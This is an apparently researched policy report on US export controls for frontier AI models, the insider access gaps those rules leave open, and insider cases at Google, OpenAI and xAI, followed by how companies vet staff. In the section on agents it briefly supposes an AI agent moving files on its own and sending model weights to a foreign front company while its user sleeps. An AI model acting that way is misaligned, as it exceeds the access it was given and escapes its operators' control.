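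Whether an employee's access counts as an export probably depends on the job. An engineer who handles the weights or source code receives technology, but one who only uses the model does not, unless one of the model's answers is itself controlled. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, argued in court on 23 June that Commerce had exceeded its powers, while Anthropic chose to negotiate.

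Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth supported the order, saying it vindicated the Pentagon's earlier break with Anthropic. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out a more careful case for it. Export rules have always covered software and intangible technology, so if officials believe that a bypass could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), who criticise the order, accept in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that a model like Mythos could give attackers a real advantage against banks and infrastructure if its safeguards failed.

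The need to act quickly is a good reason to suspend a dangerous model, but not to suspend it only for foreigners. An American criminal could have used the same bypass, and the letter did not restrict Americans. The letter protected against American criminals only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the order's breadth unprecedented and questions why Commerce singled out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that foreign customers learned from the shutdown not to rely on American AI. They point to the Chinese company Z.ai, which released an open model the next day and promoted it as free of borders. The order gave Z.ai a selling point for a model it must already have been developing.

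### Nationality as a test for access

Under the ordinary deemed-export rule, a company checks which country a person belongs to and whether the technology needs a licence for that country. The June letter removed this step, so a Canadian needed the same licence as a Russian.

The test could not be applied to customers at short notice. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, notes that users sign up without giving their nationality and can easily disguise their location. The letter also did not prohibit an American from querying the model and forwarding the answers to someone abroad. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship and nationality data. That might let it exclude fewer people next time, but users could still lie or pass answers on.

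R Street also says that the rule was impossible to apply to a foreign-born engineer in the San Francisco office. That is less convincing, because employers check their staff's right to work and file visa papers for many of them, so a company can work out which employees are foreign persons. It is less clear that excluding them makes the model safer, since the rule allows access to a citizen who secretly works for another government but denies it to a foreign researcher with no such ties. Rozenshtein warned that it can also exclude people the company needs to repair the flaw, and the government restored access to Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign staff before it lifted the order.

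Critics sometimes overstate how many employees such a ban would affect. The Just Security article cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude from similar figures that the June order barred most of the laboratories' engineers from using their own best models. But many people born abroad are now citizens or permanent residents, and some people educated abroad are Americans, so neither group matches the legal definition of a foreign person. The share of employees who meet that definition is probably lower, and the companies do not publish it.

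BIS already looks beyond nationality in its rules for some foreign offices of companies that hold American technology. Nationality alone does not bar an employee from access, but BIS presumes a risk when the employee has "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, business relationships or a salary from there. A company could apply the same test when it vets its American staff, although finding such contacts takes much more work than checking a passport.

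By July 2026, the government had still not issued a general rule on access to models. The Just Security article urged it to publish one so that companies would not have to infer the law from letters to a single competitor. The article also reports, citing The Information, that before June officials had considered barring foreign employees from frontier models but dropped the idea after companies objected. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a temporary list entry for models above stated technical limits, so that every developer would at least know in advance which models need a licence. Commerce still has the power it used in June, and could send another developer the same kind of letter with as little warning.

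## What do export controls leave ungoverned?

Most export controls are rules on transfer, which apply when an item leaves the country or information passes to a foreign person. Security inside a company depends more on rules on access, which determine which employees may use which systems for which tasks. Eight hypothetical cases show how an insider can break every access rule a company has without making a transfer that needs a licence.

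The EAR can cover an item without restricting what anyone does with it. Under the part of BIS's regulations titled *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, almost everything in the United States is "subject to the EAR", including unpublished weights on a server in San Francisco, but that status alone does not mean anyone needs a licence.

The table assumes that an American company developed the model and has not published its weights, and that BIS has not restricted the model by letter.

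| Case | Does the act need an export licence? | When could the EAR start to matter? | Could the rule prevent the act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US citizen copies weights to a personal drive and stays in the country | No | When the drive goes abroad or a foreign person sees the weights | No. BIS could punish only a later unlicensed export |
| A permanent resident secretly works for a foreign start-up | No | When the employee passes technology to the start-up | No. BIS could punish the transfer if it needed a licence |
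| A foreign researcher queries an unreleased model | Usually not | When an answer contains controlled technology | Yes, if the company screens users or tasks in advance |
| An executive uses an unreleased model against a rival or for political ends | No | Only if the executive also exports something | No, and there is usually nothing to punish under the EAR |
| A foreign firm's US subsidiary rents chips in a US data centre | No | When chips, technology or weights leave the country | No, and there is nothing to punish |
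| A researcher joins a competitor abroad with unpublished methods in mind | Usually not | When the researcher explains the methods to foreign colleagues | Hardly ever. BIS could punish a restricted release |
| A contractor reaches a restricted model through a vendor's systems | Usually not | When a foreign contractor receives controlled technology | Rarely. BIS could punish the release |
| An AI agent moves files with an employee's permissions | Not within the United States | When files reach a foreign server or a foreign person | No. BIS could punish the company if the transfer needed a licence |

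### Acts inside the United States

A US citizen who copies model weights to a personal drive may have stolen a trade secret but has not exported anything. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) exclude from their definition of an export any transfer of technology or software between people in the United States, provided the recipient is not a foreign person. The citizen could therefore give the drive to an American competitor in the United States without exporting anything.

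Taking the drive abroad would normally be an export, but the thief could usually carry it to London without a licence because no list entry covers model weights. If the thief encrypts the files to a recognised government standard, shares the key with nobody and does not mean to store them in an arms-embargoed country such as China, the trip may not count as an export. This exclusion is useful to companies that keep data on foreign servers, but it does not require that the person carrying the files had permission to copy them.

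An executive who uses an unreleased model to break into a rival's network, or to run a covert political campaign, also stays outside the export rules if everything happens inside the United States. The EAR control some changes in who uses an item or what they use it for, which they call "in-country transfers", but BIS defines these as changes within a foreign country. A data centre in Malaysia may therefore need a licence to put its chips to a new use, while a developer in California does not. The rules would not apply even if the executive emailed the campaign plan abroad, because they generally do not cover information that does not meet their definition of "technology".

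One provision forbids Americans to support the proliferation of missiles and weapons of mass destruction, even if they ship nothing. An executive might break it by using a model to help a foreign weapons programme, but would not break it by using the same model to win an election.

Foreign companies already rent chips inside the United States. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) explains that a sale to a company operating in the country is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. BIS's November rule on remote access left this route open. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft that American data centres supply about 13 per cent of China's remote access to American AI chips.

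Most of that share comes from one company, ByteDance. The Center estimates that by the end of 2026 ByteDance will be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips from American cloud companies, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. Even 10,000 chips, if each counts as a B200, would have 30 times the computing power at which BIS now requires a licence for chips in an overseas data centre. Some of this capacity may be unrelated to Chinese AI research, because ByteDance still owns 19.9 per cent of TikTok's American business.

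Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to use American ones. BIS imposed that restriction six months later. Until now, Chinese companies have probably preferred data centres in third countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home. Tan suggests that Washington may have left the gap open partly to collect such intelligence, since American cloud companies can see what their customers run and the government can compel them to share information about foreigners.

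The subsidiary could also train a model on the rented chips and send the weights to its parent in China. Sending the weights would be an export, but it would usually not need a licence unless the parent were on the Entity List or had military intelligence links. The parent could then own a model trained on chips that it could not have bought without a licence.

### Divided loyalties and borrowed logins

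A permanent resident who secretly works for a foreign start-up is probably outside the deemed-export rule. BIS's *Deemed Exports* exempts permanent residents and makes no exception for those with a second job. The University of Pittsburgh's compliance guide is stricter. It counts permanent residents as US persons only if they do not work for a foreign company or government. On that reading, the second job would make the employee a foreign person, and the American employer could break the rule without knowing it, but BIS's own guidance should carry more weight than a university's.

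The start-up, however, is a foreign person because, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes, the term includes organisations not incorporated in the United States. The employee is therefore exporting if they send technology to the start-up or describe it in a call, and may need a licence if the technology is on the control list or the start-up is on the Entity List. By the time such an export happens, the employee may have worked for both employers for a year. Some foreign offices screen for "substantive contacts", but that screening does not cover a permanent resident at the American headquarters.

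When a foreign researcher queries an unreleased model, the deemed-export test depends on what the model reveals. The test is the same whether the researcher's manager approved the work or the company had barred the researcher from the system.

Export rules come closer to controlling access in the contractor's case, because the rule on handing over encryption keys also covers passwords. The EAR also apply to people who cause a release of controlled technology to themselves. A foreign contractor who used a vendor's login to open a controlled chip design could therefore break the law without any help from the developer.

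Querying a hosted model with the same login probably releases nothing by itself. If the contractor is American, the deemed-export rule does not apply to the chip design either.

A letter from BIS could change whether a licence is required, but contractors would still be hard to classify. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes the letter of 26 June 2026, which freed named organisations "and their foreign national employees" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. That phrase does not settle whether a vendor's temporary worker counts as an employee. A separate EAR rule for foreign offices treats contract workers as employees only if they work full time, long term and exclusively for the organisation, under its direction, and sign a non-disclosure certificate. Many people who use a model through a vendor would not meet those conditions.

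### Memory and AI agents

A researcher who leaves for a competitor abroad may carry no files. Export law used to address this directly, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) counted applying "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States" abroad as a release. The current definition, which dates from 2016, has no such wording.

The clearest export now happens when the researcher explains a method to new colleagues or writes it into code they can read. The EAR also cover taking an item out of the country "in any manner", and it is uncertain whether that includes carrying it in memory. This uncertainty makes little practical difference, because few researchers can use a training method at a large company without telling anyone about it.

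Whether the conversation needs a licence depends on the subject and the employer. Sharing knowledge of how to design a controlled chip may need one. Sharing a general method for training language models usually would not, unless the new employer is on the Entity List or the researcher knows that the work is for a prohibited purpose. If someone else publishes the method first, it falls outside the regulations. Even where the law requires a licence, border officers cannot check what a passenger remembers, so BIS would have to prove later what the researcher said in a foreign office.

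The definitions of export and release do not mention AI agents, so their general wording has to be applied to an agent that moves files. Letting an agent read a file is probably not a release to a foreign person, because that term covers only human beings and organisations. If the agent copies the file from one American server to another, the file has not left the country. An export first becomes possible when the agent sends unencrypted files to a server abroad or puts them where a foreign person reads them.

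The agent's lack of legal status would not protect the company, because "any act causing" a release of controlled technology needs the same authorisation as an export. An employee who told the agent to send the files would be in much the same position as one who sent them personally. Responsibility is harder to assign if the agent acted on its own. The rules on weapons and military intelligence often depend on what the exporter knows. If an agent sent unlisted weights to a front company for a foreign army while the employee was asleep, perhaps no person had the knowledge that would have made a licence necessary.

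### Why a licence rule rarely stops an insider

A licence requirement prevents a transfer when the person planning it wants to obey the law. Nvidia's sales staff have to apply before they ship a controlled chip to Shanghai, and BIS can refuse. An employee who intends to steal model weights will not apply, so for them the rule works only as a threat of punishment. That threat may deter some people, but it doesn't apply to acts that need no licence.

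A company can use access controls to prevent transfers that an export rule prohibits. If foreign persons may not see a chip design, the company has to identify them, put the design on a restricted server and check each login. It could then add its own conditions, such as a completed background check or a manager's approval, but the export rule requires only the controls that concern the foreign person's licence. Whether a company needs a licence can depend on the destination, the recipient's nationality and identity, and the intended use, but usually not on an employee's honesty or the purpose of work done entirely within the United States.

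### Could BIS fill the gaps?

BIS can influence a company's internal security more than the eight cases suggest. Approval of a deemed-export licence can depend on the safeguards in the company's technology control plan. Just Security lists what BIS looks for in such a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. Some safeguards introduced because of one foreign engineer, such as a locked room with an entry log, also make theft harder for that engineer's American colleagues.

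BIS has prescribed access controls in other settings. Companies that make certain encryption software available for download from abroad must take precautions against unauthorised transfers, including a system that checks the internet addresses of most foreign computers and turns away those that belong to governments. In 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* set up a scheme that lets approved data centres in certain countries receive AI chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Approving operators in advance lets BIS judge each one as a whole.

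Letters are faster than either method. Within hours, the June 2026 order to Anthropic controlled who could use a model, including the company's own staff. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to. The *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), from members of Congress, describes the order as "a significant new application of export control authorities". BIS could use the same power to require a developer to adopt internal safeguards as a condition of a licence.

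A letter is less useful for a model the government does not know about. Anthropic had already released both models that Commerce restricted in June, but a developer may use an unreleased model for months before outsiders hear of it. Licence conditions bind only companies that need a licence. BIS could make most frontier developers need one by putting model weights back on the control list, because so many of them employ foreign researchers. It could then require background checks or a second person's approval before anyone copies a model. But a company could avoid those conditions by keeping foreign staff away from the weights, and its American employees could still copy the weights under whatever rules the company chose.

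## What have insiders at AI companies done?

The best-documented cases involve engineers at Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, though not all of the allegations have been proven in court. A jury convicted Google's Linwei Ding of stealing trade secrets in January 2026, and he is appealing. Prosecutors have charged OpenAI's Abdulrahman Alfozan over a hidden recorder, but he has not stood trial. xAI's accusations against Xuechen Li, who left to join OpenAI, come from a civil lawsuit.

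### The laws behind the cases

None of these cases rests on export law. Prosecutors and companies relied on laws against stealing trade secrets and secretly recording people.

| Law | What the accuser must prove | Use in these cases | Maximum penalty or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Espionage Act, section 1831 (economic espionage) | Theft of a trade secret by someone who meant or knew it would benefit a foreign government, or an organisation or agent of one | Ding: a judge overturned seven convictions | 15 years and $5 million per count |
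| Economic Espionage Act, section 1832 (theft of trade secrets) | Theft of a trade secret for the economic benefit of anyone but its owner, by someone who meant or knew it would harm the owner | Ding: seven convictions stand, under appeal | 10 years and $250,000 per count |
| Federal Wiretap Act | Use, or attempted use, of a device to intercept private speech | Alfozan: charge pending | 5 years |
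| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Someone took, used or disclosed a trade secret by improper means | xAI's civil claim against Li | Damages and court orders |

Information counts as a trade secret only if it is valuable because others do not know it, and if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Weak internal controls may therefore make it harder to prosecute or sue a thief. This is why prosecutors in the Ding case described Google's badges, cameras and login rules in several paragraphs of the indictment.

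A theft can be economic espionage even if no foreign government ordered it. The judge in Ding's case said so when he refused to dismiss the charges before trial, and the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, had reached the same conclusion in *U.S. v. Zheng* (2024). Prosecutors must still show what the thief intended or knew, and they failed to do that in Ding's case.

### What Ding copied from Google

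Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helps graphics processors, the most common kind of AI chip, run efficiently in its data centres. The job gave him authorised access to confidential documents about the hardware and the software that manages it.

The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the secrets Ding stole into seven categories. Three concern tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google designs itself, along with their machines and software. The others concern Google's graphics-processor systems and a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines. The department's earlier *Indictment* (2024) names two generations of TPU, versions 4 and 6, and the cluster management system, the software that divides work among thousands of chips. Ding took information about how to build and run the kind of supercomputer that trains a model,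 but none of the categories covers model weights.

Estimates of how much the former Google engineer took depend on what people count. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents, or roughly 14,000 pages. Prosecutors argued that 105 of these were trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. After the verdict, the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* put the theft at more than 2,000 pages. That figure may cover only those 105 documents.

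Ding started copying on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year. He pasted material from Google's files into Apple Notes on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account. Google had a data loss prevention system, which monitors and logs certain transfers out of a network. Prosecutors said that copying the material through Notes helped Ding avoid immediate detection, perhaps because the PDFs no longer looked like the original documents.

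Within a month of the first upload, the head of a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered to make Ding chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. Ding then spent nearly five months in China, attending meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, to build cluster management software. According to a company document for colleagues, the team had experience with Google's platform and would "just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding did not tell Google about either company, although his contract barred outside work that competed or conflicted with Google's business.

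Ding's lawyers said he had copied personal notes to help him remember his own work, and that the documents were not trade secrets. "You can be a bad employee," one of them told the jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*. Prosecutors replied that the copying followed the progress of his businesses. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reports that they said Ding uploaded more Google documents when investors asked for technical details. However, The Wire China notes that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the secrets to anyone.

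### How Google found out

Google first noticed a problem about 18 months after the copying began. On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files, this time from China to a second personal account, and Google detected the transfer. When an investigator questioned him on 8 December, he said he wanted evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but did not mention the earlier uploads or his two companies.

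The signed statement achieved little. The Department of Justice says Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so he did it after promising that he no longer had them. He had booked a one-way flight to Beijing on 14 December.

Around 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing the month before. It then suspended his network access, locked his laptop remotely, searched the records of his past activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Security staff collected his devices on 4 January 2024, and the FBI searched his home two days later, the day before his flight.

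Google already had many of the controls that security guides recommend. Only staff who needed these documents for their jobs could open them, but Ding was one of those staff. Google also limited network access for employees travelling in China, yet he uploaded files from there. Its systems compared the location of each login with the employee's badge records, but a colleague scanned Ding's badge in California on three days while he was in China, including 8 December, the day Google's investigator questioned him.

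The activity logs worked best. Google used them to reconstruct the copying more than a year later, and they provided evidence for prosecutors, though they did not stop the copying. Google could have used the logs sooner. According to the indictment, Ding admitted on 8 December to uploading files to a personal account, but Google found the earlier uploads only three weeks later, after it learned about the conference. A search of his full history on the day he admitted this might have revealed them before he made another copy.

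Google also lacked a reliable way to discover employees' outside affiliations. Its contracts banned conflicting work, but enforcing the ban depended on the employee admitting to the work or someone else noticing it. Ding pitched his company to investors while still employed by Google. Information from outside the network revealed more about his conduct than the alert about his upload did.

### The verdict and the sentence

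On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found too little evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that his conduct would.

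The problem was largely timing. The charges covered copying between June 2022 and April 2023. Prosecutors had evidence that Ding later wanted to work with organisations controlled by the Chinese state, and he applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai in late 2023. Chhabria told them at a hearing that he found it very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors pointed to the December download as part of the same crime, but Chhabria said they had not presented it to the jury as a theft. *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026) adds that a defendant's ineptitude can weaken the proof of intent. Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

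The theft convictions survived because they required no link to a state. On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. The fine was $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026), but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* (2026). Either amount is small compared with what Google's chip designs might be worth to a rival, so the sentence may do little to deter a thief with a wealthy buyer. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

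The US government then acted against the Chinese businesses without needing to prove espionage. On 19 October it imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and on four organisations connected with MiraclePlus, the start-up programme that had taken a 7 per cent stake in Zhisuan. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The government used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a 2023 law aimed at foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant thefts of American trade secrets. It had first used the law only in February 2026, against a Russian broker and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions may make investors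 more careful about where a founder's technology came from, which a prison sentence for one engineer does not do.

### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was wrapped in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. On 9 October, the FBI arrested Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025. He is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken communications (Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026).

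That charge is narrower than the public discussion of the case. Prosecutors do not have to prove that Alfozan took a trade secret, worked for a government or even captured a useful conversation. When announcing the arrest, however, the FBI director spoke of protecting super intelligence technology and the director of national intelligence spoke of foreign threats. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), a repost of an Associated Press report, notes that the criminal complaint does not explain what Alfozan might have wanted to do with the recordings.

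The evidence in the complaint is mostly circumstantial. Cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to enter it. He had also used a productivity tool to ask about the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. The room had no camera when someone installed the recorder. OpenAI added one after the recorder was found, and the FBI says the new camera filmed Alfozan walking in and checking behind the television. He also allegedly left a bag containing his wallet, his identification and a second recorder in another room.

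OpenAI fired Alfozan and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. It said this early in the investigation, and the statement does not cover conversations in the room, where executives often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. An engineer who could not open a restricted research document might therefore have heard its main points there. RAND's experts feared that an important method could leak in a similar way, through an overheard call.

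Prosecutors soon went further, claiming in court that Alfozan had support from Saudi Arabia and warning that more charges could follow, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI Employee Accused of Planting Device Had Saudi Backing* (2026). They were asking Judge Alex Tse to keep him in jail as a flight risk, and Tse agreed on 19 October. EconoTimes' *Judge Keeps Former OpenAI Engineer Alfozan in Custody in Recorder Case* (2026) mentions his Saudi contacts and the help his family had received with travel. These facts may suggest that he could flee, but they are much weaker evidence that he was spying.

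The defence asked for Alfozan's release again in November. It said in its motion that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. CNBC obtained the motion, and Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) quotes it. Prosecutors answered that the defence wrongly assumed their investigation was complete, and pointed to Alfozan's "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia".

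Tse ruled for the defence on 24 November. He cited insufficient evidence that Alfozan was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Alfozan had to pay half of the $1 million bond, and three long-term friends guaranteed the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). His lawyer expected him to wear an ankle monitor. The ruling weakens the claim of state backing for now, but it does not decide whether he planted the recorder.

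If the complaint is right, OpenAI did not control physical access effectively. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, report researchers' view that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. In this case those controls would have to include locks, cameras and searches of meeting rooms, because file permissions do not protect conversations. Checking previous employers might not have helped either. Alfozan had worked at Meta and then at a start-up, according to Slashdot's *More Details on Arrested Saudi OpenAI Employee* (2026), which relays a New York Times report.

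Detection was much faster than at Google. Staff found the recorder about two days after someone installed it, and the company used camera footage to link it to a suspect. OpenAI says its AI models also helped it understand the device and trace where it came from. But a colleague can stumble on a recorder behind a television. An employee who remembered what executives said, or recorded them on a phone in a pocket, would have been harder to catch.

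### xAI's suit against a departing engineer

Companies often learn about suspected theft when an employee leaves for a competitor, and many of these disputes go to civil court. In August 2025 xAI sued Li, an engineer who worked on its Grok models. The company alleged that he had copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal system shortly before he resigned to join OpenAI, and that he had recently sold about $7 million of xAI shares. It also alleged that he had tried to hide the copying and later admitted to taking files.

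A civil suit can produce results much faster than a prosecution. A federal judge in California temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI within days of the suit, while Ding's trial began almost two years after his indictment. A temporary order like Li's protects the company while the case proceeds and is not a final finding that the employee stole anything.

xAI also sued OpenAI, which it accused of hiring its staff to obtain its secrets. The same judge dismissed that complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to file an amended one. She found that xAI had described what its former employees did without adequately alleging misconduct by OpenAI itself. The distinction is important for any company that loses staff to a rival. Proving that an engineer left with files does not prove that the new employer asked for them or used them.

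xAI says that its restriction on copying from a work laptop failed, and that it discovered the copying only after Li had resigned. Companies might catch some copying earlier by checking engineers with sensitive access when they give notice or sell a large number of shares. Most people who do either are not stealing anything, so a company would have to investigate many innocent employees to find one thief. A court order can prevent an engineer from using stolen files at a new job, but the engineer may still remember what was in them.

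### Did export rules play any part?

Export officials were involved in the Ding case even though prosecutors did not charge him with an export offence. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan*, the Justice and Commerce Departments coordinated the charges through their joint Disruptive Technology Strike Force. Two of the prosecutors worked in the Justice Department's Counterintelligence and Export Control Section, so they would have known how to bring an export case if they had thought it stronger.

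Some of Google's chip designs may have been controlled technology, but Ding started copying more than four months before BIS introduced its controls on AI chips. To charge him under the EAR, prosecutors would have had to prove an unlicensed export of particular documents, whereas for theft they had to show that he took Google's secrets for someone else's benefit. Google had given Ding access to the designs for his work, and prosecutors did not allege in the indictment that this access broke the deemed-export rule.

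Export law is even less suited to the alleged acts of Alfozan and Li. A recorder in San Francisco transfers no technology until someone retrieves the recording and passes it on. Much of what executives discussed there, such as product plans and business strategy, is generally not controlled technology. Li moved from one California company to another.

Insiders do face export charges over stolen or diverted hardware. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* mentions one example, the charges against a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over shipments to China.

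### What the court cases leave out

A case reaches a criminal court only if the company notices the misconduct and reports it, and a prosecutor agrees to take it. A company may prefer to dismiss the employee quietly, because a trial attracts publicity and can expose the secrets it is trying to protect. Skilled thieves are also less likely to appear in court records than clumsy ones. Ding, for example, pitched his company in public and left 1,000 files in an account he controlled. An engineer who copied less and told nobody might have been harder to catch.

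Prosecutors' priorities affect the sample too. In April 2025, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country. If he was right, court records will overstate the share of insider theft with Chinese connections and understate theft for American competitors, which is more likely to end in a private settlement or a civil suit. A company that based its vetting on the nationalities of past defendants would copy this bias into its own rules.

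Some kinds of insider barely appear in these court records because their conduct may not be a crime. An executive who misuses an unreleased model has not necessarily stolen a secret or intercepted a conversation, and a careless employee usually lacks the intent that these laws require. No one in these cases was charged with stealing a frontier model's weights. This may be because controls on weights work better than controls on documents, or because thefts have gone undetected.

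Nobody publishes the share of people with sensitive access who misuse it in a given year. To calculate it, researchers would need to know how many incidents companies had found, including those that ended in a warning or a dismissal, and how many people had access. They would also need to estimate how many incidents went unnoticed. Companies keep even the first two numbers private, so outsiders cannot tell whether a handful of insiders have stolen from them, as Ding did, or hundreds.

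## How do organisations vet staff and check outside affiliations?

Organisations with sensitive technology usually vet people according to the damage they could do. For most employees, an AI company might only check names against government lists, but it might also interview the referees of anyone who can copy a frontier model's weights. The main templates are export compliance and government security clearances. Neither fits an AI company exactly, because export compliance concerns only foreign persons and clearances draw on government records that a private employer cannot see. Nobody knows how common insider misuse is, so a company also has to decide how many innocent people it is willing to investigate.

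### Technology control plans

Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have used technology control plans for decades to manage deemed exports. Under BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024), the plan that a company submits with a licence application only has to keep the technology from foreign persons who are not covered by a licence or exception.

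BIS looks for six elements in a plan. Its list predates 2013, so the examples below illustrate what an AI company might do and are not BIS requirements.

| Element | Example at an AI company |
|---|---|
| Management commitment to export compliance | A named executive answers for the plan and can refuse an engineer access |
| Physical security plan | Locked rooms for work on controlled chip designs |
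| Information security plan | Restricted servers, and logs of what staff ask an internal model and how it answers |
| Personnel screening procedures | List checks for everyone, and deeper checks for sensitive jobs |
| Training and awareness programme | Briefings for foreign staff on their access limits, and for American colleagues on what they may share |
| Self-evaluation programme | Regular audits of whether people's actual access matches the plan |

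Just Security recommends logging the questions put to an internal model and its answers, because the model can generate controlled information that no stored file contains. In other industries, a record of who opened which file is usually enough.

BIS's list does not specify how thorough screening should be. The *Technology Control Plan Template* from Tennessee Tech, a public university, requires at least a check against government lists of restricted parties. It leaves blanks for the type of background check and for the screening of contractors. Screening procedures can therefore range from running names through a database to spending weeks on interviews.

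BIS also assesses the individual when it reviews a licence application. It uses the person's CV to judge whether the technology might reach unauthorised users, so the applicant must explain any gap in employment or education and list all military service. If BIS grants the licence, the company normally has to report each year on the employee's immigration and job status.

The reporting ends if the employee gets a green card, because the company no longer needs a licence. But a green card doesn't change the employee's family, investments or contacts abroad. A company that relied only on export compliance would therefore stop checking people for a reason that has little to do with risk.

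Companies that need no licence do not have to submit a plan. Just Security argues that every frontier developer should have one anyway if its foreign staff might access controlled information. A developer could apply the same procedures to its American staff, who can also steal that information.

### Matching the checks to the access

The US government grades its own jobs by risk. The eCFR's *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements*, part of the online edition of federal regulations, divides national security positions into three levels according to the damage their holders could do. Just Security proposes a similar scale for AI companies:

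| Access | Check | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status, and names against government lists | Export compliance |
| Querying unreleased models, or testing them for weapons or hacking ability | Review of substantive foreign contacts | ITAR section 126.18 |
| Moving raw weights, or disabling a model's safeguards | Detailed questionnaire, judgement of the person's whole record, continuous vetting | SEAD-4 clearance guidelines |

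Checking applicants against government lists is cheap, but it finds only people who are already listed and who apply under their own names. Anthropic told investors before its stock-market listing in November 2026 that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). A list check is therefore of little use until the company has verified the applicant's identity.

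The review of foreign contacts borrows from the ITAR, the State Department's rules for military items. Section 126.18 lets approved foreign companies share unclassified military technology with certain employees from third countries without asking the department about each one. The employer can rely on a security clearance from its own government. Otherwise it must have employees sign a non-disclosure agreement and screen them for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries. The eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees* lists these contacts:

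- regular travel to such a country, or a home there
- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals
- business relationships with people from there
- a salary or other continuing payments from there
- continued allegiance to the country, or other acts that suggest a risk of diversion.

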